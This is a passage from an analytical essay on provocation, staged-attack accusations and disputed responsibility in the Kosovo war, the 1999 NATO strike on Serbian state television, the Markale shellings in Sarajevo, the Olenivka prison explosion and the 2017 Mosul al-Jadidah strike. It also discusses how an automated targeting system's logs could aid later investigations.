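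Arman Grigorian accepts most of Kuperman's facts but doubts that they amount to moral hazard, which would mean that the intervening powers encouraged violence they did not want. In his view, they wanted the violence, prepared for it, and probably chose not to take steps that could have prevented it. Gorani's story about the 5,000 deaths fits this reading at least as well as Kuperman's, though one diplomat's remark is weak evidence of what any government intended.

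Bílková adds that insurance involves two parties, while a war like Kosovo's involves at least three. The state facing the rebellion decides how to respond, and its decision helps determine whether atrocities happen. Kuperman acknowledges the related puzzle of why the prospect of intervention would embolden rebels without deterring the government. He suggests several answers, including wishful thinking on both sides and a government's desire to discourage other groups from rebelling.

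There is strong evidence that some KLA leaders expected reprisals and saw a use for them. The evidence is weaker that the hope of intervention caused the war, partly because Serbian repression gave Albanians ample reason to rebel even without that hope.

To avoid rewarding provocation, Kuperman would have outsiders withhold intervention that helps rebels unless the state's retaliation is grossly disproportionate, and do more to help groups that stay peaceful. *Why R2P Backfires*, a later restatement of the argument, makes the exception for cases where the state has targeted civilians. Such a rule would weaken the incentive to provoke, but it would also give governments a reason to describe every massacre as a response to provocation, and the villagers who lost protection would seldom be the people who had provoked the state.

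### Guilt for the reprisals

Provocation does not lessen the guilt of those who carried out the reprisals. The KLA could count on reprisals only because Serbian forces were willing to attack villagers, when they could have pursued only the gunmen. Unlike an army fooled by a planted cue, Serbian forces knew whom they were attacking.

Serbian forces' guilt for the mass expulsions in 1999 is just as clear. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, whose summary Balkan Witness reproduces, found that Serbian forces organised the expulsions deliberately and systematically, and that NATO's bombing did not provoke them. Holding KLA leaders responsible for endangering their own people does not lessen that guilt, because both groups can bear serious responsibility for the same deaths.

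A court has since convicted Thaçi and Krasniqi of other crimes. Kosovo Specialist Chambers' *Hashim Thaçi and co-defendants found guilty of war crimes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 judges sentenced each to 25 years for war crimes that included 96 murders. The victims were people the KLA saw as opponents, including other Kosovo Albanians. The presiding judge noted that the trial did not deal with the crimes Serbian forces had "undoubtedly committed". The verdict, a first-instance ruling, caused anger in Pristina, according to OBCT's *Kosovo, anger and disappointment for the conviction of KLA leaders* (2026).

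### The bombing of RTS

At 2:20 a.m. on 23 April 1999, NATO bombed the central Belgrade studio of Radio Television of Serbia (RTS), the state broadcaster. Part of the building caved in, and 16 employees died. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* states that there was no doubt that NATO had hit its intended target or that technicians and production staff were working inside.

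NATO's main justification was that the Yugoslav army and civilian broadcasters shared a network with more than 100 radio relay sites, so military messages could travel over civilian equipment. The RTS building also housed a large satellite dish. The same night, NATO hit relay buildings, towers and transformer stations, two of which powered parts of the air defence system.

But NATO officials also spoke of dismantling Milošević's propaganda machinery. On 8 April they had said that Serbian television could become "an acceptable instrument of public information" if it carried six hours of uncensored Western news a day. That offer fits poorly with the military argument, since an army could use a relay station just as well whatever news the channel carried.

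Under Additional Protocol I, a building is a military target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A committee set up by the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) applied this test when it reviewed NATO's bombing campaign. It considered the strike on the television station RTS legally acceptable insofar as NATO aimed to disrupt the communications network, but found propaganda alone a more doubtful basis. The committee contrasted RTS with Radio Mille Collines, which had incited killing during the Rwandan genocide, and concluded that silencing propaganda was only a secondary aim of the strike.

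The committee weighed the deaths against the military advantage of the wider attack on the network, and found that the casualties were high but did not appear clearly disproportionate. For the studio strike alone, 16 deaths seem a very high toll, because broadcasting reportedly resumed within hours. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, later said that NATO had known Serbian television had other ways to stay on air.

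The committee recommended against opening an investigation. The prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted this in June 2000 (Amnesty International, 2000). Her decision not to pursue a criminal case left some questions about the strike open. The committee had relied entirely on documents and had not visited Yugoslavia. CBS News (2000) reported that the committee had not interviewed the people who directed or carried out the bombing. Amnesty called the strike a war crime. NATO's secretary-general, George Robertson, denied this, according to RFE/RL.

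The committee also did not settle whether NATO had given enough warning. NATO officials allegedly told Amnesty that a specific warning would have endangered the pilots, but Western journalists' employers had reportedly told them to stay away from the building. Some Yugoslav officials may therefore have expected the attack too. The committee thought that if they did, the Yugoslav authorities might be partly responsible for the deaths, but NATO would still have had a duty to warn civilians.

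Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, said in a BBC programme in March 2000 that Yugoslav officials had known the television station was a target and could have moved people out, but had probably left them there for propaganda reasons. Blair had publicly defended attacks on Serbian media, so he had an interest in this explanation.

### What the Belgrade court found

On 21 June 2002, a Belgrade court convicted Dragoljub Milanović, the former director of RTS, of causing "grave danger to public security" by failing to evacuate his employees. CPJ's *Former RTS director convicted for failing to protect employees in NATO bombing* (2002) puts the sentence at ten years, as do most other reports, but Peric Zimonjic's *Head of Serb TV jailed over deaths in Nato air raids* (2002) puts it at nine and a half.

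The court found that Milanović had known the building might be a target and had not protected the people inside. A Reporters Without Borders statement carried by IFEX (2002) quoted the judge as saying that Milanović had disobeyed an order to move staff to temporary offices. The Croatian news agency Hina reported that he had ignored instructions from RTS's own security staff. The judge described his conduct as "premeditated negligence" and added that the sentence did not absolve NATO. Milanović maintained that he was not guilty, and his lawyer argued that his orders had come only from the government and Milošević.

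After the war, critics accused Milanović of deliberately endangering junior employees to increase civilian casualties and discredit NATO. The victims' families believed he had kept staff in the building to help Milošević win a propaganda victory. The reported verdict did not establish that he intended staff to die, as distinct from failing to protect them, or that he kept them there for propaganda.

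Some circumstantial evidence supports the accusation. Peric Zimonjic reported that hundreds of important offices and ministries stood empty during the air raids, while only RTS kept full shifts. RTS had plans to relocate, but the editor-in-chief had shelved them. In 2000, Reporters Without Borders had already accused RTS executives of deliberately not telling employees about the coming attack. Milanović did not answer when asked at his trial why he had not moved the station.

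A less sinister explanation is that he risked his employees' lives to keep the channel on air. A state at war had good reason to want uninterrupted television, and an evacuation might have looked like surrender. The quick return to air counts somewhat against this, since it suggests RTS could have broadcast from elsewhere. But a backup that worked in an emergency might not have supported normal programming for weeks.

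The finding that Milanović disobeyed an evacuation order also complicates the claim that Milošević's government planned the deaths. If the order was genuine, someone in authority had tried to get the staff out. But Milanović's lawyer suggested that he had contrary instructions from above, in which case responsibility might extend much higher. Vlasta Banković, whose daughter Ksenija died in the building, believed that it did, saying after the verdict, "It's not only Milanovic I blame."

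Even if the accusation is true, nobody had to make the building look military, because NATO had already chosen to strike it for its own reasons. Leaving civilians inside a target that an enemy has announced takes no technical skill, and the person responsible can plausibly call it negligence afterwards.

### Who gained from the deaths

The KLA got most of what it wanted. For years, reports of abuses in Kosovo had little effect on Western governments, and Carnegie Council's *A Credibility Problem in Kosovo* (2001) observes that NATO countries took up the cause only after the KLA emerged. Serbian forces left in 1999, and Kosovo declared independence in 2008. Kuperman reports that the rebels had no regrets, because the retaliation had done less harm than they expected, though families who had lost relatives may have disagreed.

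The reprisals were a disaster for Belgrade because they increased support for the KLA among Kosovo Albanians, Albanians abroad and foreign governments, and helped bring about the intervention that ended Serbian control. Returning Albanian refugees then drove most of Kosovo's Serbs out of the province.

Milošević's government gained much less from the deaths at RTS than the KLA had from Serbian reprisals. Critics accused the government of exploiting the deaths in its campaign against NATO, but the bombing continued for almost seven more weeks and ended with Yugoslavia's capitulation. Milošević needed to persuade the governments bombing Yugoslavia to stop, while the KLA had needed to persuade governments that were already threatening Belgrade. Far fewer people had also died at RTS than in Kosovo. After the war, the suspicion that the regime had sacrificed its own employees caused a public outcry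 in Serbia. Milanović's trial began only after Milošević fell from power in October 2000.

NATO's strike interrupted Serbian television for only a few hours, and critics have called it a war crime ever since, though the tribunal never prosecuted anyone for it. The victims' families sued 17 NATO members at the European Court of Human Rights. The court rejected the case in December 2001 because Yugoslavia had not been under those states' jurisdiction when they bombed it.

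## Markale and Olenivka: disputes over who carried out an attack

The warring sides disagreed about who shelled Markale market in Sarajevo and who caused the explosion at Olenivka prison in occupied Ukraine. Bosnian Serb leaders said the Bosnian government's army had shelled its own civilians. Russia said Ukraine had killed its own captured soldiers, and Ukraine said Russia had killed them and blamed Ukraine. By contrast, nobody disputes that NATO bombed RTS or that Serbian forces attacked Kosovo's villages.

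Both disputes involved accusations of staging, and neither attack was a lured strike. An army that claims an enemy lured it into a strike faces a similar dispute but is in a weaker position, because it admits that it fired and has to prove what the enemy intended.

### The market shelling of February 1994

During the Bosnian war, Bosnian Serb forces held the hills around Sarajevo and shelled the city for more than three years. The army of the mainly Muslim Bosnian government held the city. Shortly after noon on 5 February 1994, a 120 mm mortar shell exploded in the crowded Markale market, killing more than 60 people and wounding more than 140.

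UN artillery experts reported ten days later that either side could have fired the shell. NATO had not waited for their report before giving the Bosnian Serbs an ultimatum, on 9 February, to pull back their heavy weapons.

Most of the investigators agreed that the shell came from the north-northeast. A shell that lands at a slant leaves an elliptical pattern of marks on the ground, which shows the direction it came from. In that direction, the government's front line was about 2,300 metres from the market and the Serb front line about 2,600 metres. A shell fired from behind the Serb line would have travelled more than 2,600 metres, but the UN team could only put this shell's distance between 300 and 5,551 metres.

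The answer came in December 2003, when the ICTY convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo. Two of the three judges found that the shell had come from Serb-held territory. They relied on the shell's tail-fin, which had buried itself in the ground, and reasoned as follows:

1. Measurements of the crater and the surrounding marks put the angle of descent at about 60 degrees, and at no more than 65.
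2. A mortar shell's explosion throws its tail-fin backwards at about 150 metres per second. A shell travelling more slowly than that would not have left its fin in the ground.
3. Local experts measured the hole at 20 to 25 centimetres deep. Digging in that far takes roughly another 50 metres per second, so the shell must have landed at 200 metres per second or more.
4. To reach that speed, the crew needed at least four of the six extra propellant charges they could attach. A shell fired with four charges and landing at 65 degrees travels more than 4.5 kilometres.

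The majority then repeated the calculation with figures that favoured Galić. Even if the fin had gone only 10 centimetres into loose ground, the shell would still have come from about 3.6 kilometres away, well behind the Serb line. Residents also reported hearing a heavy weapon firing from that direction.

Local experts had measured the hole the day after the explosion, but nobody used its depth to work out the shell's speed until the trial, so much of the delay came from interpreting the evidence.

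The result of the same calculation depended on what the ground was made of. A defence expert, Vilicic, first assumed solid concrete and worked out that the shell must have landed at 529 metres per second for the fin to dig in so deep. That seemed to rule out a mortar, because no known mortar can reach that speed. When told that the ground was a thin layer of asphalt over sand and stones, he cut the figure to about 268 metres per second, close to what a mortar firing from the hills could achieve.

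In his dissent at the ICTY, Judge Nieto-Navia accepted the findings on the shell and its direction, but not on the distance it had travelled, because French peacekeepers had dug out the tail-fin before anyone measured its angle. Later that day a UN officer, Major Russell, measured an angle of 67 to 73 degrees, and a steeper descent means a shorter flight. The only measurement of the hole's depth was also taken after the digging.

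The majority's cautious calculation largely resolves the point about depth, but it still assumes a descent angle of 65 degrees. Without air resistance, a mortar's range varies with the sine of twice that angle, so a descent at 73 degrees would reduce 3.6 kilometres to about 2.6, almost exactly the distance to the Serb front line. The doubt is therefore reasonable, but it requires both Russell's steepest angle and a hole half as deep as the experts measured.

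The majority also found that the crew had aimed at the market. This was harder to believe, because a mortar cannot reliably hit such a small area with one shot. A UN expert said that if the market was the target, the hit was a "fluke". But a government crew firing from a kilometre or two away would also have needed luck, so the improbability lends little support to the staging theory. A Serb officer told UN investigators that his side had fired 30,000 to 40,000 rounds into the city in the previous year, and asked why they cared so much about one. With that many rounds, one was likely to hit a crowd eventually.

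On appeal, the judges let the finding on Serb origin stand but rejected the finding that the crew had aimed at the market. They still considered the shelling an example of a deliberate attack on civilians, according to the ICTY's *Stanislav Galić sentenced to life imprisonment by Appeals Chamber* (2006). They raised Galić's sentence from 20 years to life.

### August 1995 and the silent radar

On 28 August 1995, another mortar shell exploded in the street outside the market. The ICTY put the toll at 34 dead and 78 wounded, but IWPR, a news organisation that covered the trials, reported 37 dead, and an indictment quoted by Detektor (2010) listed 43.

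This time the UN reached a conclusion almost at once. An early report left it unclear where the shell had come from, so the UN commander, General Rupert Smith, asked for a review. The technical team concluded beyond reasonable doubt that Serb forces had fired the shell. NATO started bombing Bosnian Serb positions during the night of 29 August.

Before the bombing began, the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić spoke to Smith three times. He denied responsibility, said the Bosnian government had carried out the attack to discredit his army, and asked for a joint investigation. The trial judgement against Galić's successor, Dragomir Milošević (no relation to the Serbian president), found no evidence that a joint investigation took place.

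The defence argued that the shell could not have been fired from Serb territory because UN radar had not detected it. The ICTY (2007) judgement cites the UN's explanation that the radar could detect a mortar fired from up to 950 metres away, but that a shell fired from between 1,500 and 3,000 metres would have passed beneath its beam. The front line was 1,050 metres from the market.

A prosecution expert, Richard Higgs, calculated that the shell could have come from about 900, 1,600, 2,400 or 3,000 metres away, depending on the propellant charge. Only the first distance was inside government territory, and a shot from there should have appeared on the radar. The radar recorded no shot, which suggested that the shell came from the Serb side, provided the radar was working properly. A UN general, Cornelis Nicolai, warned that its coverage might have been incomplete.

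Witnesses also disagreed, including two UN observers at the same post overlooking the city, Thomas Knustad and Paul Conway. Knustad was sure that he would have heard a mortar firing from government territory. Conway still blamed the Bosnian army in 2015, arguing that Sarajevo's terrain could have muffled the sound (Detektor, 2015). Nicolai's testimony at first seemed to help the defence, but he then said that investigators had established "with 99 percent reliability" that the attack came from the Serb side (SENSE, *DEFENSE CONTESTS MARKALE 2 SHELLING*).

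At trial, the defence suggested that somebody had set off planted explosives by remote control and brought in bodies from elsewhere. Its medical expert pointed to footage in which a body appeared where earlier there had been only a cardboard box, but he had seen no autopsy reports. Higgs replied that a planted shell would have needed a frame to hold it, and investigators had found no trace of one. Other witnesses said the street was too crowded for anyone to have arranged bodies unseen. The judges found that Serb forces had fired the shell.

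The ICTY's appeal judges overturned Milošević's conviction for this attack. The *Summary of the Appeals Judgement Prosecutor v. Dragomir Milošević* (2009) explains that he was in hospital in Belgrade at the time and that the trial judges had not established that he ordered the shelling. The appeal judges therefore did not need to review who had fired. Someone who hears only that a court overturned the conviction could easily believe that it had cleared the Serb side.

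In the same appeal, the judges did reject a finding about where the fire came from in another attack, in which two shells killed two people at the Baščaršija flea market in December 1994. Investigators knew which direction the shells came from, but both armies had positions in that direction, and only one witness had pinpointed the source, judging by sound. The judges thought Serb forces had most likely fired the shells but overturned the conviction for that attack for lack of proof.

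### The barrack at Olenivka

On the night of 28–29 July 2022, explosions hit a barrack holding Ukrainian prisoners of war at Olenivka, in the Russian-occupied part of Donetsk region. At least 50 prisoners died and 151 were injured, according to UN Ukraine's *OLENIVKA* (2024). Many belonged to the Azov Brigade. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that their captors had moved nearly 200 Azov prisoners into the barrack a day earlier.

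Russia said that Ukraine had hit the prison with HIMARS, a US-made rocket system. Ukraine's human rights commissioner, Dmytro Lubinets, said that Russian media were already filming supposed HIMARS fragments in the barrack by 11 o'clock, apparently that morning (RBC-Ukraine's *Terrorist attack on Olenivka colony*). Lubinets speaks for one party to the dispute, but Russia made its accusation long before any independent investigator could test it.

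The UN secretary-general set up a fact-finding mission, then disbanded it after five months because it had never gained access to the Olenivka prison. Russia kept UN monitors out, and the authorities there disturbed the physical evidence.

A separate UN human rights team worked from photographs, video and interviews with survivors whom Russia had released in prisoner exchanges. In July 2023, almost a year after the explosion, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said HIMARS had not caused it, The Kyiv Independent reported. A fuller report followed in October. Even one HIMARS rocket would probably have done far more damage to the barrack and its surroundings, and witnesses had heard several explosions. Footage appeared to show an impact on the inside of the western wall and two possible holes in the roof, according to The Moscow Times (2023).

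At Olenivka, the damage looked consistent with a projectile travelling from east to west, though the UN could not identify the weapon or the firing point. At Markale in 1994, the direction of fire did little to establish who was responsible, because the line of fire crossed territory held by both armies. The direction is more informative at Olenivka because Russia controlled the land to the east. But some weapons can turn in flight, so the end of a projectile's path does not prove where it came from.

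ABC News' *Survivors and UN report blame Russia for explosion* describes the team's 100-page internal analysis, which drew partly on interviews with 55 freed prisoners and concluded that Russia had planned and carried out the attack. The UN never publicly blamed Russia. Its public findings go no further than ruling out HIMARS, which disproves Russia's account but doesn't show who attacked the prison.

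New testimony was still emerging in 2026. A freed prisoner told Горбатенко (*Оленівка 4 роки потому. «Щось здетонувало зсередини»*, 2026) that something had detonated from inside. This could mean a planted bomb, which would implicate the captors more directly than a projectile would. But a shell that came through the roof and burst inside might have seemed much the same to a prisoner woken by it. In August, Azov officers described how the lists for the barrack had been drawn up before the explosion (LB.ua, *Військові Азову розповіли як формувався список бараку 200 в Оленівці*, 2026).

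Their account matters because the late transfer is suspicious but does not prove that Russia planned the killings. Some potential witnesses remain out of reach, since Russia was still holding 46 of the wounded in July 2026, according to Чиренко (2026), in *Росія утримує в полоні 46 військових, поранених під час теракту в Оленівці*.

### How long it took to assign blame

In each case, governments made accusations or acted on them long before a court or the UN had finished examining the evidence.

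| Attack | Early claims and actions | First UN finding | Later findings | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markale, 1994 | NATO issued an ultimatum after four days | After ten days: either side could have fired | In 2003, judges found Serb origin; an appeal in 2006 left this standing | The distance of fire |
| Markale, 1995 | Mladić accused the Bosnian side, and NATO began bombing the next night | Within two days: Serb forces fired | In 2007, judges agreed; the 2009 appeal did not review the point | The exact firing position |
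| Olenivka, 2022 | Russia blamed HIMARS the same day | After almost a year: not HIMARS | An internal UN analysis blamed Russia | The weapon and who used it |

Investigators' access explains much of the difference. UN officers reached Markale within hours in 1994, although they damaged some of the evidence by digging out the fin. They could not inspect the Serb-held hills to the northeast, which UN observers had been unable to enter since October 1993. At Olenivka, Russia controlled the building, the prisoners and the area from which the projectile probably came.

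The UN reached its conclusion quickly in 1995, but the trial judges made the same finding twelve years later. However, the UN's first report had expressed doubt, which gave the defence an argument it could use years later.

### Why both kinds of false charge can work

A false accusation against an enemy is more likely to be believed if people really died and the accusation comes early. Whoever controls the site can show journalists fragments and keep out anyone likely to question them. The accused side then has to prove that it did not fire, which is difficult without seeing the evidence. Russia's HIMARS story circulated for almost a year before the UN publicly rejected it, and people who believed it may never have heard the correction.

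A false charge of staging can succeed more easily because it only has to create doubt. The accuser can point to anything odd about the attack, such as a radar that registered nothing or a disagreement between experts, without fully explaining how it was staged. The accuser can also use investigators' honest mistakes. One UN officer made a mathematical error that spoiled his analysis of the 1994 crater, and UN investigators of another Sarajevo shelling that year used the wrong firing tables. Mladić also gave up little by requesting a joint inquiry, and the request made his denial sound more sincere.

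The charge is more persuasive because it is occasionally true. The ICTY's *JUDGEMENT SUMMARY* in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, reports that the judges accepted that the Bosnian government side had at times fired on territory it controlled to blame the Serbs. It wanted to provoke foreign intervention, as some KLA leaders later did. But the judges found that such incidents "pale in significance" beside the Serb fire on the city, and rejected Karadžić's attempt to explain the campaign this way. One judge, Melville Baird, dissented on the 1994 market shelling.

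A calculation with invented numbers shows why that comparison matters. Suppose the government's forces fired 2% of the shells that hit civilians in Sarajevo, and that some puzzling detail is three times as likely after a staged attack as after a real one. Someone who knows the 2% figure should raise the probability of staging to about 6%. Someone abroad who knows nothing about the siege and starts at 50% will raise it to 75% after learning the same detail, and so conclude that the attack was probably staged. The 2% figure may be too low a starting point for Markale, because a side that stages attacks would presumably choose crowded places and politically useful days.

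Court judgments have not ended the argument. Galić still denied ordering the shelling when he testified for Karadžić in 2013, years after his own conviction became final (Detektor, 2013). At Mladić's trial, a British officer said the evidence on the 1994 attack suggested "the Serbs couldn't have done that" (Detektor, 2015). The officer had served with the UN, which made the claim harder to dismiss as Serb propaganda.

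False claims that an attack was staged also make it harder to believe an army when it blames its enemy for civilian deaths, as the US military did in its disputed account of the 2017 al-Jadidah strike in Mosul.

### What an automated system's records could add

Better records could have shortened both disputes, although they would have come from parties suspected of the attacks. A complete firing log from every mortar northeast of Markale would have shown whether one of them fired shortly after noon on 5 February 1994. Launch logs from Ukraine's HIMARS units could have helped test Russia's claim about Olenivka within days.

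In a lured strike, investigators would usually know who fired but would need to find out why the target looked military. If the attacker's software kept a full target file, the file could show when the system first flagged the site, which images and signals it used, how it labeled them, and how long a person spent on the review. Strike video could show what the operator saw. Investigators with the saved images and the same version of the software could rerun the analysis with the suspicious object masked. If the military label disappeared, they would have good evidence that the object had caused the error.

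Older images might reveal that the object appeared two days before the strike, but this would not show who put it there or why. The file might also embarrass the army that released it, for example by showing that the reviewer ignored a report of families in the building. The army would then have a reason to publish only the part that showed the deception.

Outsiders have good reason to distrust records that an army selects itself. On the day of the 1995 Markale attack, the Bosnian Serb corps ordered its units to report any heavy fire at Sarajevo that morning. Mladić then told Smith that his own investigation had cleared his forces. Smith did not believe him, and the trial judges later found that those forces had fired the shell. A digital log would have sped up such an internal check but not made its result more credible.

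Missing log entries are also hard to interpret. The lack of a radar detection in 1995 meant little until investigators knew which trajectories the radar could detect. Similarly, a gap in a targeting log could mean that nothing happened, that the software did not save that kind of event, or that somebody deleted the entry. Investigators would need to know the system's settings and test them, but an army may refuse to disclose them because enemies could use them to deceive the system again.

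Video can be disputed too. In the Milošević trial, the defence used footage of the street to suggest that somebody had moved bodies. The judges used footage of the same scene to check a smaller point about undamaged bicycles standing against a wall, and saw someone move one there after the explosion. Today, sceptics could also suspect that software had generated the whole recording.

An army could reduce some of this distrust by giving a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each log as soon as the system writes it, so that any later change to the log could be detected. The fingerprint would not reveal that an entry was missing from the original log, or that a cue the sensors recorded accurately had been planted. Investigators would still need evidence from outside the army, such as commercial satellite images and interviews with survivors, and would have to reach the site before anyone cleared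 it.

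## Mosul, 2017: the strike the US military said was baited

On 17 March 2017 a US aircraft bombed a house in Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers from the Islamic State (ISIS). More than 100 civilians sheltering there died. The US military accepted that its bomb had hit the house, so the dispute was over why so many people died, and not, as at Markale and Olenivka, over who attacked. US investigators concluded that ISIS had packed explosives into the building, and the officer who led them called it a setup. Survivors and neighbours said the house had held neither snipers nor explosives.

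This case is closer to a lured strike than anything in Kosovo or Sarajevo. But people, not an automated system, spotted the snipers, relayed the request and approved the strike.

### The house in al-Jadidah

ISIS had held Mosul since 2014. In October 2016 more than 100,000 ground troops began an offensive to retake it, with air support from a US-led coalition (Watson, 2017, *Voices from the Battle for Mosul*). They took the eastern half by late January and then turned to the west. As the troops advanced, ISIS fighters drove residents out of districts that were about to fall and into areas ISIS still held. The fighters also knocked holes in the walls between houses, which let them move around unseen from the air.

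One man told Human Rights Watch (2017) that on 9 March fighters ordered his family and at least 45 others out of a four-block area of al-Jadidah, a district in west Mosul. He took his family to a friend's large house about 200 metres away. By 15 March about 140 people had gathered there, and he left because it was too crowded.

The owner, Tayseer Abu Tawfiq, was a respected businessman who took in anyone who needed shelter. *US air strike turned a home in Mosul into a death trap*, an Associated Press (AP) story published by Gulf News, explains why people thought the house was safe. It stood away from the main road and had only two storeys above its basement, so it seemed a poor position for a sniper. Abu Tawfiq said "I can't turn people away" when a neighbour warned him the night before the strike about having so many people in one place.

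### From two snipers to one bomb

The fullest official account comes from the US Air Force general who led the investigation, Isler (2017), in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*. Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service (CTS), an elite force, had held the same front line for three days. It faced 35 to 40 ISIS fighters in the next sector and attacked them at about 7 a.m. on 17 March. Isler describes what followed:

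1. CTS observers saw two snipers firing on their soldiers from the southwest corner of the house's second floor, which was its top storey.
2. The observers asked for a coalition strike. Their battalion and brigade commanders approved the request, and an Iraqi forward air controller worked with coalition advisers to plan it.
3. The request went to the coalition's strike cell in Erbil, a control centre for air and artillery strikes. Staff there looked at intelligence on enemy forces nearby, the position of friendly troops and past reports of where civilians lived. Weapons experts chose a bomb and fuse that would kill the snipers and limit other damage.
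4. The officer in command of the cell, called the target engagement authority, identified the snipers as ISIS fighters, decided that the rules of engagement allowed an attack and approved it.
5. At 8:24 a.m. the aircraft dropped one GBU-38, a satellite-guided bomb in the 500-pound class that carries 192 pounds of explosive. CTS observers reported that it had destroyed the snipers' position.

The bomb fell less than an hour and a half after the CTS attack began. Gibbons-Neff reports in *Pentagon Confirms Airstrike Killed More Than 100 Civilians in Mosul* that the snipers opened fire about an hour into the advance, so the time to review the strike was probably much shorter. The strike was the sixth of 81 times that the coalition used weapons to support the CTS that day.

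The approving officer expected the blast to stay on the second floor, but the house collapsed. Isler counted 101 civilians killed inside it and four in the building next door, besides the two snipers. Another 36 people whom witnesses or the media placed at the house remained unaccounted for. The man who had left on 15 March came back to help rescuers and gave Human Rights Watch similar figures. He said they recovered at least 100 bodies while relatives searched for another 37 people.

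### The evidence for a trap

Isler's main finding was that the bomb set off a much larger amount of explosive already in the house. Analysts calculated that a GBU-38 should have damaged no more than 16–20% of the building, only at the front of the second floor. The bomb had come through the northern part of the roof, at the front, yet the crater and the heaviest structural damage were at the rear. Isler estimated that the hidden charge contained more than four times as much explosive as the bomb, which means at least 768 pounds (about 350 kilograms).

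A bomb-disposal team also found traces of PETN and nitroglycerin, which did not match the contents of a GBU-38. ISIS used PETN in detonating cord, but the group had laid bombs all over the district, so such traces might have been found at many houses. The crater is stronger evidence, because it is hard to see how a bomb that exploded in the roof at the front could have made a crater at the back. But the coalition did this analysis itself, and the published summary gives the conclusions without the measurements or modelling.

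Isler also found that ISIS knew about the families. A man who lived next door testified that fighters had told him to take his own family north by the morning of 17 March. The fighters said ISIS would not be at fault for what happened to his family if they stayed.

In the written summary, Isler wrote that ISIS had "deliberately staged" the explosives, but he did not say why. He went further at a Pentagon briefing in May. "They put a lot of work into this setup," he said. According to WEIS Radio's *US airstrike in Mosul caused explosion*, which carried ABC's report, investigators believed that ISIS had rigged the house and posted the snipers there to draw a strike that would kill the civilians.

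Isler acknowledged that the United States had no video or eyewitness account of fighters planting explosives, according to The Quint's *More Than 100 Lives of Civilians Claimed in the Battle for Mosul*. Cloud had prevented constant surveillance for the two days before the strike, and Isler thought the fighters could have planted the explosives quickly and out of sight.

### What survivors and neighbours said

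The AP spoke to seven witnesses and survivors before the United States released its findings. All said nobody had forced people into the house. Ali Zanoun, one of two people the AP said had survived inside it, spent five days under the rubble and lost more than 20 relatives. He had seen a sniper on a roof about 300 metres away. Asked whether fighters had ever entered Abu Tawfiq's house or fired from it, he said, "Never." A man named Khalid, who had left on the afternoon of 16 March, was angry at the suggestion of a booby trap and asked whether it was logical that he would have stayed in a house with explosives.

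The official findings did not change residents' minds. "There were no explosives in the house, only families," Ahmed Abdul Karim, who had been sheltering across the street, told AP the day after the findings were released. The investigation did find, as residents had said, that the civilians had gone to the house voluntarily.

Timing might explain part of the disagreement. Khalid could not have known what happened in the house on the night of 16 March. The man who left on 15 March had seen no explosives either, but he had seen fighters moving between this house and its neighbours through holes in the walls. A survivor told Human Rights Watch that he saw one ISIS fighter pass through the building at about 8:15 a.m., nine minutes before the bomb hit. That conflicts with Zanoun's "never", but it does not establish that the house held two snipers and a third of a tonne of explosive.

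The accounts of where people were in the house are harder to reconcile. According to the AP, the women were in the basement and the men on the two floors above, while Isler placed all the civilians on the lower two levels. If the AP's description still held that morning, some of the men would have been on the same floor as the snipers and the explosives. Fighters could have cleared the top floor overnight and brought the explosives in through an upstairs wall, but neither Isler's summary nor the witnesses describe anything like that.

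The witnesses had little reason to protect ISIS, which had driven several of them from their homes. Fear had not stopped Khalid from criticising the group. He told reporters that its fighters had forced him out at gunpoint, though he withheld his surname because he had relatives in areas ISIS still held.

### A trap for whom?

Even if Isler was right about the snipers and the explosives, ISIS may have meant the explosives for Iraqi soldiers and not wanted an airstrike. In Amnesty International's *At Any Cost*, a resident of another west Mosul neighbourhood describes ISIS ordering people out of homes near the front line and rigging the buildings, because the CTS would reach them first. ISIS might also have been using the house to store explosives. *Defeat by Annihilation*, an analysis from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, found that ISIS had filled the outer districts it was defending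 with fighting positions and caches of explosives and ammunition.

The position of the charge fits either purpose. Isler placed it at the rear of the second floor, the same end of the building from which the snipers were shooting. Fighters who planned to retreat through the walls might have stored explosives there or left them for the soldiers following them. If the snipers were there to draw an airstrike, they would have been sitting beside a charge they expected a bomb to set off. That is also possible, since ISIS had plenty of fighters who were willing to die and sent nearly 1,000 car bombs against the offensive.

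The warning is also ambiguous. It suggests that ISIS expected the area to be destroyed, but not that it wanted civilians to die. The neighbour who spoke to Human Rights Watch said a fighter had told him and the owner of the large house that everyone should leave before morning. If ISIS had needed civilians to die in the house, it would have had little reason to tell them to leave. Perhaps the fighter was preparing an excuse, or did not know about a plan made by others. A simpler explanation is that ISIS was clearing people from an area where it intended to fight.

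Some fighters also seem to have valued civilians mainly as protection. One resident told Amnesty that an ISIS fighter wished the group had also used human shields in east Mosul, because they were working so well in the west. That remark makes sense only if civilians were deterring attacks.

If the physical findings are sound, ISIS most likely fought from a house occupied by civilians and kept or rigged explosives there without caring much who died, though a deliberate lure remains possible. The table compares the case with the elements of a lured strike.

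| Element | At al-Jadidah |
|---|---|
| Civilians at the site | Present |
| Signs of a military target | Two snipers, according to US and Iraqi forces; residents deny it |
| Signs that were false | Missing on the official account, because the snipers were real |
| An enemy that knew about the civilians | Alleged, with some support from a neighbour's testimony |
| An enemy that wanted the strike | Alleged, without direct evidence |
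| Automated targeting | Missing |

Real snipers would have made their position a military target, so nobody mistook a harmless building for a dangerous one. If ISIS deceived anyone, it did so by concealing the families and the explosives.

### "Trying to bait the coalition"

The coalition publicly accused ISIS of baiting strikes long before Isler finished his investigation. On 30 March its spokesman, Colonel Joseph Scrocca, told reporters that ISIS had moved on from using human shields to "something much more sinister". He said it was smuggling civilians into buildings where the coalition would not see them and "trying to bait the coalition to attack", so that it could exploit the outcry and deter later strikes. Hiding the civilians would make this a lure rather than a shield. Cronk (2017) reported the claim for the Pentagon's news service in *ISIS Hostage-Taking Caught on Video; Mosul Deaths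 Go To Formal Investigation*.

Scrocca said that ISIS had held civilians in likely target buildings at least three times, according to Stars and Stripes (2017). He also described a video from the previous day in which fighters forced civilians into a building, killed one who resisted and then used the building to fight the CTS.

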